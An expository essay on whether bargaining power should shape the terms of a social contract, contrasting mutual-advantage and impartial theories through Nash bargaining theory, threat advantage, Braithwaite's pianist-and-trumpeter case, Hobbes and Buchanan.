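# Bargaining Power in Mutual-Advantage and Impartial Theories of the Social Contract

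## Two ideas of agreement and the terms of a bargain

Social contract theorists justify moral or political rules by appeal to an agreement among the people who must live under them. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant all used the idea, and John Rawls revived it in the second half of the twentieth century. Its modern defenders disagree about whether a party's strength may shape the terms. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, can share 100 units of some good if they agree how to divide it. If they don't, Ann keeps 40 units and Ben gets nothing. The disagreement is about whether Ann's 40 units should affect the just division.

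Someone who thinks that what Ann could get alone should affect the division might let her keep her 40 and split the other 60 equally, so that she ends with 70 and Ben with 30. Someone who disagrees might start from equal shares of 50 and depart from them only for reasons such as need or effort. Both divisions leave Ann and Ben better off than no deal, so each has some reason to accept either one. But if Ann could get 60 alone, an equal split would leave her 10 worse off than no deal, and nobody who cared only about her own share would accept it. A theorist who still calls the equal split just has to explain why Ann should accept a loss, while one who guarantees her the 60 has to explain why what she could have had without Ben bears on justice between them.

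### Agreement for gain and agreement among equals

Contractarianism is the view that moral or political rules are those that self-interested parties would each gain by accepting. Contractualism is the view that rules must be justifiable to each person as an equal, regardless of that person's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry traces contractarianism to Hobbes, names the philosophers David Gauthier and Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan as its modern representatives, and places Rawls and T. M. Scanlon in a rival tradition that descends from Kant. Some philosophers reserve "contractualism" for Scanlon's theory alone, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, theories within each camp often differ as much as the two camps do.

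One difference is what the parties know. Gauthier's parties know their own talents and holdings, and therefore know who could do without whom. Rawls has his parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are. But this difference alone does not separate mutual-advantage theories from impartial ones. Scanlon's parties know their own circumstances, though his theory is impartial, and Buchanan puts the choosers in his mutual-advantage theory behind a partial "veil of uncertainty".

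The parties' motives differ too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, a contractarian party tries to maximise her own interests in a bargain, while a contractualist party pursues her interests in a way she can justify to others who have their own interests. A contractarian party may also want to justify herself, but only to get others to cooperate. Contractarians need not believe that real people are this selfish. Many want to answer a sceptic who asks why anyone should be moral, and an answer that assumed moral motives would not persuade the sceptic.

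Rawls is harder to place because his parties are self-interested. Each of them looks after everyone only because she might turn out to be anyone, and the commitment to fairness comes from how Rawls designs the choice, not from the parties' motives. Bargaining strength affects the terms when the parties know about it and are willing to use it, and both conditions hold in Hobbes and Gauthier. Rawls removes the knowledge, so his Ann does not know that she is the one with the 40. Scanlon keeps the knowledge but changes the motive, so his Ann knows she has the 40 but must still find a reason for a larger share that she can offer Ben as an equal.

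The two ideas also differ on what makes the result binding. Hobbes thought that people bind themselves by consenting, and he called covenants "artificial chains". David Hume objected that their ancestors' consent does not bind people living now, and Ronald Dworkin later objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Most contemporary theorists no longer think the contract creates an obligation the way a signature does. They treat it as a test of what reasons people already have.

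For a contractarian, the reasons to keep the rules come from each person's own advantage. Ann should keep them because she does better under them than without any. But she might do better still if she cheated while Ben kept them, and Ben can reason the same way about her. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. A contractarian therefore has to show that it is rational to keep the agreement as well as to make it. For a contractualist, a rule binds Ann because she could not give Ben a justification for breaking it, and she has reason to stand in a relation of mutual recognition with him whether or not it benefits her.

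In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political theorist Brian Barry contrasted the two traditions as "justice as mutual advantage" and "justice as impartiality", labels that closely match contractarianism and contractualism. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, reports the questions that Barry later asked of any theory of justice: why people behave justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how the two answers connect. A mutual-advantage theorist answers that people behave justly to advance their own interests, and that rules are just if they come from an agreement that improves everyone's position. In Barry's own theory, the parties know their circumstances, as Scanlon's do. They want principles that others with the same desire could accept, and they adopt only rules that no one could reasonably reject. Barry also recognised a hybrid, justice as reciprocity, in which people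 want to act fairly but the rules still come from mutual advantage.

Rawls's theory combines elements of both ideas. Stark observes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls models the parties as Kantian agents whose personhood grounds their claims, but also accepts Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of equal ability.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

A theorist who lets bargaining strength count needs a way to say how much it counts. Economists have a standard description for this, which goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It has few parts, and Ann and Ben's case already contains most of them.

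The feasible agreements are all the divisions the parties could adopt, including lotteries such as a coin toss for the whole 100. If the parties reach no agreement, Ann gets 40 and Ben gets 0. This pair of payoffs is the disagreement point, and each party's own payoff is their fallback. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the disagreement point as the "status quo", but social contract theorists disagree about what it is. Hobbes takes it to be a state of nature, while Buchanan looks to the rules people currently live under.

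Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can cause disagreement alone. Self-interested bargainers will therefore never settle on terms that give one of them less than her fallback, so Ann will refuse 39.

The cooperative surplus is what the parties can gain by agreeing, beyond the sum of their fallbacks, here 60 units. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a seller who would sell her house for as little as £50,000 and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. They are bargaining over the £20,000 difference.

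An agreement is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. If Ann and Ben have 100 units to divide, a deal that gave Ann 60 and Ben 30 would fail this test, because either of them could have the remaining 10 at no loss to the other. Splits of 70–30, 50–50 and 100–0 all pass, so efficiency doesn't determine who should get what.

The last part is utility, a number that represents how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, including outcomes that involve risk. Bargaining theorists measure it separately for each person, and both the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nash illustrates his theory with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter small possessions. Under the deal his solution selects (the one that maximises the product of their gains), Bill gives Jack a book,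 a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's utility numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't show that Bill did better out of the trade, because doubling every one of Jack's numbers would describe the same preferences equally well and the solution would still select the same exchange.

This is also why we should be somewhat cautious about the surplus of 60. We can add Ann's 40 and Ben's 0 because they are amounts of one divisible good. If they were utilities, their sum would be meaningless, and we could measure only each party's gain on her own scale.

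Once a theorist has written down the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point, nothing else about the case affects the analysis. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same payoffs count as the same bargaining problem, however different they are physically, and that critics have attacked the theory for this. Ann may have grown her 40 units in her own garden or may be planning to take them from Ben's, but the bargaining problem is the same as long as the payoffs are the same. A contractarian who thinks the history of a fallback matters has to account for it earlier, when deciding which numbers to write down.

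A rule for solving such problems can also be understood either as predicting what rational bargainers will agree to, which Kıbrıs takes to be Nash's intention, or as recommending a settlement, as an arbitrator would. Even if a rule accurately predicts what Ann can extract from Ben, that alone is not a reason to think she should have it.

### Where bargaining power comes from

Bargaining power is whatever improves a party's terms. It has several sources, and a theorist can object to one of them while accepting another.

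The most obvious source of bargaining power is a good fallback, although it helps less reliably than people tend to assume. Muthoo separates two ways in which Ann's fallback of 40 might enter the talks. It could be an outside option, which she gets only by walking away for good. If she and Ben are equally patient and would otherwise have agreed on 50 each, Ben can ignore her threat to leave for 40, and the split stays at 50–50. If her outside option were 60, Ben would have to match it. Alternatively, some event beyond their control might end the talks at any moment and leave Ann with her 40. They are then bargaining only over the remaining 60, and if they are equally patient and equally averse to risk, they will probably divide it evenly, which gives 70–30. So even between purely self-interested parties, whether Ann's 40 affects the split depends on how the bargaining works. Muthoo adds the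 inside option, which is what a party enjoys while the talks continue, as when a seller who likes living in her house is in less of a hurry to sell it.

A threat works by lowering what the other party would get without a deal. Nash's 1950 model excluded threats by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) dropped that assumption and extended the theory to situations where threats play a role. Suppose that Ben would keep 20 units without a deal and that Ann could destroy them by giving up 5 of her own. If the parties always split the surplus equally, Ann gets 60 when she cannot make the threat and 67.5 when she can. The extra 7.5 is her threat advantage, which she gains because she can hurt Ben more than she hurts herself. Rawls had this kind of gain in mind when he dismissed the principle "to each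 according to his threat advantage".

The threat has to be credible, and Ann may not want to pay the 5 once talks have failed. Muthoo gives the example of a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million dollars. However severe the penalty, the policeman can extract only half the money, because he gets nothing if he reports the theft and the thief knows it. Negotiators sometimes solve this problem by making it harder for themselves to back down, as when a government stirs up public opinion before trade talks. If both sides do this, the talks may deadlock.

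Patience and attitude to risk affect the terms of a bargain even when neither side makes a threat. If the buyer of the house is desperate and the seller can wait, Muthoo suggests, the price may end up at £69,000, with nearly the whole surplus going to the seller. He expects the poor to be generally less patient than the rich, so that poverty itself worsens a person's terms. Risk aversion has a similar effect, because the more cautious party will give up more to avoid a breakdown. Kıbrıs models a country negotiating to join the European Union that wants to keep a high tariff on the Union's goods. When both sides are risk-neutral, Nash's solution sets the tariff halfway along the scale. When only the candidate becomes risk-averse, the tariff falls to a third of the way along.

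Finally, a theorist can assign each party a weight. In the weighted version of Nash's rule, the weights are between zero and one and sum to one, and a larger weight brings a larger share of the gains. With equal weights Ann gets 70. If her weight is two thirds, she gets her 40 plus two thirds of the 60, which makes 80. Economists often call these weights "bargaining power", but the label explains little, because a weight may stand in for an advantage that the model leaves out, such as skill at haggling, or express a judgement about whose interests should count for more. Nash's original rule gives everyone the same weight because he assumed that the parties were equal in bargaining skill.

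Mutual-advantage theorists can differ over which of these sources they allow. Gauthier, probably the most influential contemporary contractarian, excludes coercive threats. His parties know their own strength, but under a condition he calls the Lockean proviso, they may not bring to the bargain what they gained by worsening someone else's situation. Part of his reason is practical, since people have little reason to keep terms that others forced on them. Gauthier counts Ann's 40 if it comes from her own garden, but removes it before the bargaining starts if it is what she would seize from Ben. A contractarian with no such condition would leave it in.

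The two are not always easy to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism notes that there may be little difference between a person who gives up rights under threat of violence and one who accepts bad terms under threat of extreme poverty. Ben gets nothing if the talks fail, so he may accept 30 or much less, even if Ann never threatened him.

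## How fallbacks and threats decide a bargain

Many divisions would leave both Ann and Ben better off than no deal, and Nash wanted a rule that would pick out one of them. In 1950 he proposed the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks. Each bracket is one party's gain over no deal.

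Suppose Ann and Ben both value the 100 units linearly, so each unit is worth as much to them as the last. If both fallbacks are zero, an equal split gives a product of 50 × 50, or 2,500, while 60–40 gives 2,400, so the rule selects 50–50. If Ann can keep 40 without a deal, an equal split gives her a gain of 10 and Ben a gain of 50, for a product of 500. At 70–30 they each gain 30, and the product reaches its maximum of 900.

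When both parties value a divisible good linearly, as here, Ann's share is 50 plus half the difference between her fallback and Ben's. Her share rises by half a unit for each unit added to her fallback or taken from his.

### What the rule assumes

Nash didn't argue that multiplying gains is fair in itself. He showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto efficient.
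- Symmetry: parties whose positions in the bargaining problem are identical receive equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway, while the disagreement point stays fixed, does not change the agreement.

The proof starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and rescaling each party's utility so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between such a point and (1, 1) would also be feasible and have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the utilities sum to 2. Symmetry and efficiency together require (1, 1) in the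 larger set. Independence then requires the same answer in the original set, because (1, 1) is feasible there too.

Symmetry is the most contested of the four as a claim about rational bargainers, and a later section takes up that dispute. Scale invariance and independence also have consequences that not everyone will like. Suppose Ann can have at most $10, and every dollar she gives up gives Ben $10. If both get nothing without a deal and both value money linearly, Nash's rule gives Ann $5 and Ben $50. Ann might reply that they should each get the same amount, about $9.09, and add that if the deal fell through, she would lose only $5 while Ben would lose $50. These differences don't affect the result because Nash's rule involves no comparison between one person's gain and another's. If we count Ben's money in units of $10, the two positions are identical.

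Now suppose that Ben can receive at most $50. Nash's rule still gives Ann $5 and Ben $50, although Ben now gets his maximum and Ann gets half of hers. Critics of independence think that Ben's share should fall when his prospects do. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who would have settled on a bargain anyway should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the others. Gauthier's rule and the closely related Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drop the axiom and take each party's best prospect into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes a related problem with Nash's rule: a party can end up with less after new options appear that are all better for her. It concludes that no single solution is clearly best, because each violates some plausible condition.

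### Why caution is expensive

So far both parties have valued money linearly. Suppose that Ann still does, but Ben values it by its square root, and that both fallbacks are zero. Ben would then be indifferent between a coin toss for 100 units or nothing and a certain 25, whereas Ann would need a certain 50 to give up the toss. Nash's rule selects the split that maximises Ann's share times the square root of Ben's, which gives Ann two thirds and Ben, the more cautious party, one third.

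An older theory of concessions helps to explain this. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that the party less willing to risk a breakdown gives way. Suppose Ann is holding out for 60 and Ben for an equal split. If Ann gives in, she loses a sixth of her demand, so she should be willing to run a risk of breakdown of up to about 17% to get the 60. If Ben gives in, he gets 40 instead of 50, and loses only 11% on his square-root scale. He is less willing to take the risk, so he concedes. Had he valued money as Ann does, his figure would have been 20% and Ann would have conceded. The economist John Harsanyi noticed in 1956 that when concessions follow this pattern, each one raises the product of the gains until the parties reach Nash's solution. It is less clear why rational people would have to follow the pattern.

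Risk aversion is a disadvantage in bargaining even without Nash's axioms. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always increases the risk of breakdown. Two identical parties split the surplus equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that party gets less.

This tends to hurt the poor, even if they are no more timid than anyone else. Suppose that Ann and Ben have the same attitude to risk and both value their total wealth by its square root. If neither has any savings, they split the 100 equally. If Ann has savings of 900 and Ben still has none, Nash's rule gives her about 66. Her savings give her this advantage even though they are not being divided and she has not threatened Ben. An extra 50 units makes little difference to someone who already has 900, so she is more willing to gamble on getting more. For Ben,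 the first few units may determine whether he eats, so he will give up a lot to be sure of them.

If Ben is desperate enough, he does even worse. Suppose he would take 25 units for certain over anything less than a 73% chance of the whole 100, and would value 50 units as much as a 90% chance of the whole. If the parties can divide the good only in steps of 25, and Ann values it linearly, the rule gives Ann 75 and Ben 25. Ann could defend this division as fair because 25 units mean so much to Ben. Most people who think need is relevant to justice would take the same fact as a reason to think the division unfair.

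The rule isn't biased towards the rich as such, since it takes preferences as given. If Ann cared enough about Ben's poverty to prefer 75 to everything, and to be nearly as happy with 50 as with 75, the same rule could select an equal split, but Ben's share would then depend on her sympathy.

### Threats that nobody carries out

In 1953 Nash added threats to his theory, which the parties choose before they bargain. Each party first commits to a threat, an action it will take if the talks fail, without knowing what the other has chosen. They then learn each other's threats, and each makes a demand without seeing the other's. Each party gets what it demanded if the two demands are compatible; otherwise, both must carry out their threats. The threats therefore determine the disagreement point, and the parties choose them for their effect on the agreement.

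Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 100 units if they reach a deal, and would each keep 40 without one. The surplus is 20, and splitting it equally gives each of them 50. Now suppose Ann commits to destroying Ben's 40 if the talks fail, though she would lose 5 of her own units by doing so. Her fallback falls to 35 and his to zero, so the surplus grows to 65. Splitting it equally now gives Ann 67.5 and Ben 32.5. Because they reach a deal, Ann doesn't have to carry out the threat or lose the 5 units.

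Ann's gain of 17.5 is half the difference between what Ben would lose if she carried out the threat and what she would lose. A threat that hurt both of them equally would gain her nothing. If Ben could make the same threat against her, both would make it, both fallbacks would fall to minus 5, and the split would return to 50–50. When the parties divide a fixed amount that both value linearly, choosing threats is purely competitive, even though both prefer agreement to a breakdown. Anything that improves one party's terms worsens the other's by the same amount.

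Ben's 32.5 is better than the zero he would get if Ann carried out her threat, but worse than the 40 he would have kept if she had left him alone. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows more generally that a bargain struck under threat in Nash's model can leave someone worse off than a Nash equilibrium, in which neither party could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Ann and Ben are in such an equilibrium when they leave each other alone, because Ann would lose 5 and gain nothing by attacking. A contractarian who says that everyone gains from the agreement therefore has to say whether they gain compared with being left alone or with being attacked.

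Nor can we read a party's fallback off what it could guarantee itself by playing safe. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between two policies, A and B, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 1, 4 | −1, −4 |
| Ann chooses B | −4, −1 | 4, 1 |

Ann and Ben can each guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random with the right probabilities. If we take those guarantees as the fallbacks, their positions look identical and Nash's 1950 rule gives each of them 2.5. But Ben can threaten to choose A. Ann can then accept 1 while he gets 4, or retaliate with B, which leaves her at −4 and him at −1. If we take the result of retaliation as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives Ann 1 and Ben 4, the same as if she gave in.

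Nash had some difficulty showing that rational parties would reach his solution once they had chosen their threats. If Ann is sure that Ben will demand 60, she does best to demand 40, and if she is sure he will demand 30, she does best to demand 70. Many pairs of demands are therefore stable. Nash introduced a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible, and as he let it shrink towards zero, only his own solution remained stable. This may look more like a mathematical device than a reason that would persuade Ann or Ben. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop another suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue, and describe the result as "an arguably more solid foundation".

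### When a threat is credible

The 1953 model assumes that the parties must carry out their threats if the talks fail. Without this assumption, Ann would have no reason to pay the 5 after a breakdown. If Ben expects her to see this, he can insist on 50.

If Ben has some doubt, the threat loses only part of its force. Suppose both think there is an even chance that Ann would carry it out. Her expected fallback is then 37.5 and his is 20, so she gets 58.75 instead of 67.5.

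A threat is most credible when carrying it out would not hurt the party making it, or when the party would have done it anyway. A worker who threatens to take a better job elsewhere doesn't need to prove her resolve. When carrying out the threat would hurt the party, it helps to be unable to back down. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on the economist Thomas Schelling repeats his example of two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. If one driver could show that his reverse gear was broken, the other would have to back up. Having fewer options would help the first driver, provided that the other knew about the gear and could still reverse. Nash's model rules this out with a 1953 axiom that restricting a party's threats never improves its position. The axiom is plausible only because everyone in his model can already bind themselves.

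Repeated dealings can also make a threat credible. If Ann expects to bargain with Ben again, or if others are watching, she may find it worthwhile to lose the 5 now so that people believe her later. Abreu and Pearce extend their analysis to two parties who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off model. Members of a society usually go on dealing with one another, so a social contract theorist would find it harder to dismiss most threats as bluffs.

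### Unequal weights

Power can also affect the terms through the weights in the bargaining rule itself. The weighted version of Nash's solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − w),

where w is Ann's weight and 1 − w is Ben's. If both value the good linearly, both fallbacks are zero and Ann's weight is two thirds, she gets about 67.

Ann got the same split when Ben valued money by its square root. The rule then maximised her gain times the square root of his share, which has the same effect as giving him half her weight. Equal weights and a fallback of 33 for Ann would also have produced 67. Someone who saw only the final division could not tell whether Ann owed her share to a fallback, to Ben's caution or to a larger weight. Removing everyone's threats and equalising their fallbacks does not guarantee equal terms, since unequal weights would still favour one side.

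Weights can also offset a strong fallback. If Ann could keep 40 without a deal, a weight of one sixth would bring her down to 50. But no weight could bring her below 40, because weights only divide the surplus. A theorist who thinks Ann should get less than her fallback has to change the disagreement point or give up the bargaining model.

Nash's symmetry axiom rules out unequal weights. Without it, his other three axioms don't determine a single agreement, because any fixed pair of positive weights satisfies them. Unequal weights can be reasonable, for instance when a single landowner bargains with a whole village. Giving each side half of the surplus would treat the landowner as equal to the whole village rather than to each villager.

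### The pianist and the trumpeter

Soon after Nash published these tools, Richard Braithwaite used them to try to settle a question of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, in his 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagines two bachelors, Luke and Matthew, who live in adjoining flats with hardly any soundproofing. Each is free only between nine and ten in the evening, when Luke likes to play classical piano and Matthew likes to improvise jazz on the trumpet. Neither can move out or legally stop the other from playing, and they ask Braithwaite how to divide the evenings fairly.

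Both men would most like to play alone, and both would next prefer to listen to the other. They differ about the remaining two outcomes. Luke would rather have silence than have both of them play at once, while Matthew would rather have both play than have silence. If we give each man's worst outcome a utility of 0 and his best a utility of 1, their preferences are:

| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
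| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumes that if Matthew and Luke fail to agree, both will play. This is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew has a threat advantage. Braithwaite recommends that Matthew play alone on 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke on the other 17. He accepts that this favours Matthew, and says the only reason is that Matthew minds the noise less than silence.

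To reach these figures, Braithwaite needed to compare the two men's gains, which utility scales do not allow. As the philosopher Patrick Suppes explains in a review of the book (Suppes 1958), Braithwaite built on an earlier method by Howard Raiffa and added a common unit of utility. Each man has a cautious strategy, which secures the best payoff he can guarantee himself, and an aggressive one, which holds the other's payoff down as far as possible. Braithwaite set the exchange rate between their utilities by assuming that each man would gain equally from switching from his cautious strategy to his aggressive one while the other remained cautious. He then chose the division of evenings that gives both men the same gain over both playing at once.

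Nash's rule doesn't need a common unit, and it gives Luke a much smaller share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Luke gets one evening in 14 and Matthew gets the other 13. Letting the two men choose their threats, as in Nash's 1953 model, would not help Luke, because playing is the best threat for both.

We can see how much of Matthew's share comes from the noise by supposing that both men would stay silent if the talks failed. The table gives Matthew's share of the evenings under each assumption. It includes a version of Raiffa's method that treats the distance between the worst and best outcomes as equal for both men.

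| Rule | If both would play | If neither would play |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 13/14 (93%) | 29/42 (69%) |
| Raiffa | 16/23 (70%) | 11/23 (48%) |
| Braithwaite | 26/43 (60%) | 17/43 (40%) |

Starting from silence, with Braithwaite's unit held fixed, exactly reverses his recommendation and gives Luke the 26 evenings, which supports his explanation of Matthew's advantage. That explanation accounts less well for Nash's answer, which still gives Matthew more than two thirds of the evenings when silence is the alternative. Luke does badly there partly because he gets half of his maximum utility just from listening to the trumpet, while Matthew gets only two ninths of his from listening to the piano. Giving up an evening therefore reduces Luke's gains by a smaller proportion than it increases Matthew's, and Nash's rule keeps moving evenings to Matthew until this is no longer true.

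It is also doubtful whether both men would play if they failed to agree. Luke would do better to stop and listen if Matthew were already playing, and Matthew would do slightly better to stop if Luke were. Both threats therefore face the credibility problem. Matthew's is probably easier to believe, since by carrying it out he would lose only a ninth of the distance between his worst and best outcomes, while Luke would lose half of his.

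Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt but doubted the common unit. Braithwaite defended it mainly with geometrical arguments about symmetry, and Suppes did not think two quarrelling musicians would see these as a reason to accept the arbitrator's advice. Braithwaite's method also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option that neither man would choose could change how many evenings each gets. Rawls and Barry later raised a more basic objection by questioning whether Matthew's tolerance of noise should count in his favour at all.

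Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences fully, but in practice an arbitrator would have to ask Luke and Matthew about theirs, and both would have a reason to lie. Under Nash's rule, Luke could more than triple his share of the evenings, from one in 14 to five in 21, by convincing the arbitrator that he minded the noise no more than silence.

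## Hobbesian agreement and the case for following power

Braithwaite let Matthew's threat advantage affect the division of the evenings, but he gave Luke little reason to regard the result as just. Contractarians have an argument for letting terms follow bargaining power that goes back to Hobbes, who used it to defend equal terms because he thought people were about equally able to harm one another.

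### Equal terms and the power to kill

Hobbes starts from natural equality in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He accepts that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but argues that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in prudence, because it comes from experience. As evidence, he says, probably half joking, that almost everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom.

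Because nobody is safely superior, people who want the same thing have equal hopes of getting it, and each has a reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this a war of everyone against everyone, even when nobody is fighting, as long as everyone knows that fighting may start. Few people will farm or build if others can take the results, so everyone has about the same terrible fallback.

In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition, Hobbes argues that peace requires equal terms. If people are equal by nature, they should acknowledge it. If they are not, people who think themselves equal will still refuse to make peace on unequal terms, and so "such equality must be admitted". Hobbes adds that nobody making peace may keep a right that he would not let everyone else keep. Everyone gives up the liberty to do whatever they like but keeps the rights they need to live, such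 as control of their own bodies and access to air and water.

These equal rights need not lead to equal shares. Hobbes rejects the idea that selling for more than one paid is unjust, and says that the just value of a thing is whatever the parties are content to give. If Ben freely agreed to take 10 of the 100 units, Hobbes could not call the division unjust. He does put some limit on hard bargaining, because another of his laws requires people to accommodate one another. Someone who insists on keeping what is superfluous to him and necessary to others may be cast out of society.

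Hobbes's second argument for equal terms applies even if people are not really equal, provided that ignoring someone's refusal is risky. If Ann could safely ignore Ben's refusal, his belief that he was her equal would give her no reason to offer him equal terms. Hobbes discusses a similar case in Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, where a defeated man promises to serve the victor in exchange for his life and bodily liberty. The victor may then use the man's labour, goods and children as he sees fit. Hobbes says that this authority comes from the promise, not the victory, and that a captive in chains who has promised nothing may justly kill his master. He argues that the promise is binding even though it was made out of fear. Otherwise no subject would have to obey, because people who set up a sovereign by agreement also do so out of fear, in their case of one another.

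Hobbes insists that a conqueror has the same rights as a sovereign whom the people chose. But people who choose a sovereign have accepted equal terms among themselves, while the vanquished accept what the victor demands, and Hobbes lets the victor keep any right denied to them. Fear of death gives people who can kill one another a reason to accept equality, but it also gives people a reason to submit to someone they cannot resist. Hobbes also says that groups too weak to defend themselves may flee or submit, whichever seems more likely to save their lives.

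### Buchanan's natural distribution

Buchanan wanted a theory that would work whether or not people were equal. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people, A and B, who share an island without any law. Each can spend effort on producing goods, guarding them or taking the other's. They eventually reach a point where neither could do better by changing only his own behaviour (chapter 4, *Constitutional Contract*, on Econlib). Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the "natural distribution", a term he borrows from Winston Bush.

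What each person has at this point depends on his skill at producing, stealing and defending goods, and on his tastes and surroundings. Neither has agreed to this division or has property rights in what he holds. But each can predict roughly what he will end up with, and Buchanan thinks they cannot negotiate until they have such a starting point.

Guarding and stealing take effort that could have gone into producing more goods. Both parties can therefore gain from what Buchanan calls a disarmament contract, in which each cuts back on attack and defence in return for the other doing the same. This doesn't yet commit them to respecting each other's property, and the more productive party may have to give up something extra to secure that commitment. Suppose A is the more productive farmer, while B is bad at farming but good at stealing. If each man kept what he produced, B would be worse off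 than in anarchy, so A has to give him some goods before he will agree. B gets these goods because he can steal, not because he is poor, so a neighbour who farmed just as badly but could not steal would get nothing.

If the difference in strength is very large, the strong may be able to kill the weak, or may prefer to let them work and take nearly everything they produce. The disarmament contract might then resemble slavery. The weak would agree to work for the strong in exchange for a little more than bare subsistence, and both sides would save the effort of fighting. Buchanan concedes that this is a "somewhat tortuous" way to interpret slavery, but says he included it to make his framework fully general.

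Carole Pateman rejected the framework for this reason, arguing that without prior equality the original pact creates a society of masters and slaves. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, replies that Buchanan was explaining how such institutions could arise, and did not think this justified them. I think this answers only part of the objection, because Buchanan also wanted reforms to have the consent of everyone whose rights they changed. As Meadowcroft points out, this seems to mean that slaveowners would have to consent to abolition, which in practice would mean compensating them.

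Meadowcroft proposes to repair Buchanan's theory by adding a right to leave any arrangement one finds intolerable, which he thinks Buchanan's own individualism can support. This right would distinguish agreements people want from those they make under duress and others maintain by force. It would also change the bargain, since a slave who may leave would compare the terms with life elsewhere rather than with what the master would do to him if he refused. This would help him only if he could survive elsewhere.

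### When the balance of power shifts

Buchanan starts any reform from the existing rules, but thinks that a natural distribution always lies underneath them. In chapter 5, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* (Econlib), he gives an example in which A would have 10 units in anarchy and B would have 2. Each gains 5 when they disarm, which leaves A with 15 and B with 7. Later A comes to think that each would have 6 in anarchy. He now regards his 15 as vulnerable, and may accept 13 for himself and 9 for B in exchange for greater security.

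| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original anarchy | 10 | 2 |
| First contract | 15 | 7 |
| Anarchy after the shift | 6 | 6 |
| Renegotiated contract | 13 | 9 |

When there are many people, A has less to fear from any one of them and relies on an enforcing agent, such as the state. But Buchanan expects the agent to grow reluctant to punish violations as the terms move further from people's "renegotiation expectations", the range of terms they could reasonably hope to get by renegotiating. He argues that more people will break rules that fall outside this range because they no longer feel morally committed to them. The community must then either spend more on enforcement or change the rules.

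The relevant power is the power people would have without the current rules, which may have little to do with their present wealth. Buchanan expects people who own a lot of land or capital to be more open to reform than people who earn the same from their own abilities, because owners would struggle to keep much of their property in anarchy. He suggests that this partly explains why the heirs of rich families sometimes seem unusually concerned with justice. But abilities can lose their value too, and a concertmaster's skill may be worthless in what he calls the Hobbesian jungle.

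### The compliance argument

Hobbes and Buchanan suggest a more general argument for letting terms follow power, which we can put like this:

1. Rules of justice work only if each party complies with them.
2. A party will comply only if she does better under the rules than she would with no agreement.
3. Stronger parties do better with no agreement than weaker ones do.
4. Therefore, just terms must reflect the parties' power.

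The first premise is too strong, because most rules survive some violations, and a state can force people to comply. Buchanan himself says that a government with enough determination can maintain almost any set of rights. But someone has to enforce the rules, and they will probably not last if those who could overthrow them have no reason to keep them. This makes the premise more plausible for the strong than for the weak, since a slave may have good reason to break the rules but no power to overthrow them.

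The second premise assumes that people care only about what they get. This is false as a general description, because many people will accept a loss for the sake of fairness. But a contractarian trying to persuade a moral sceptic can't rely on that willingness, and even an impartial theorist may worry about a society that depends on its most powerful members being generous.

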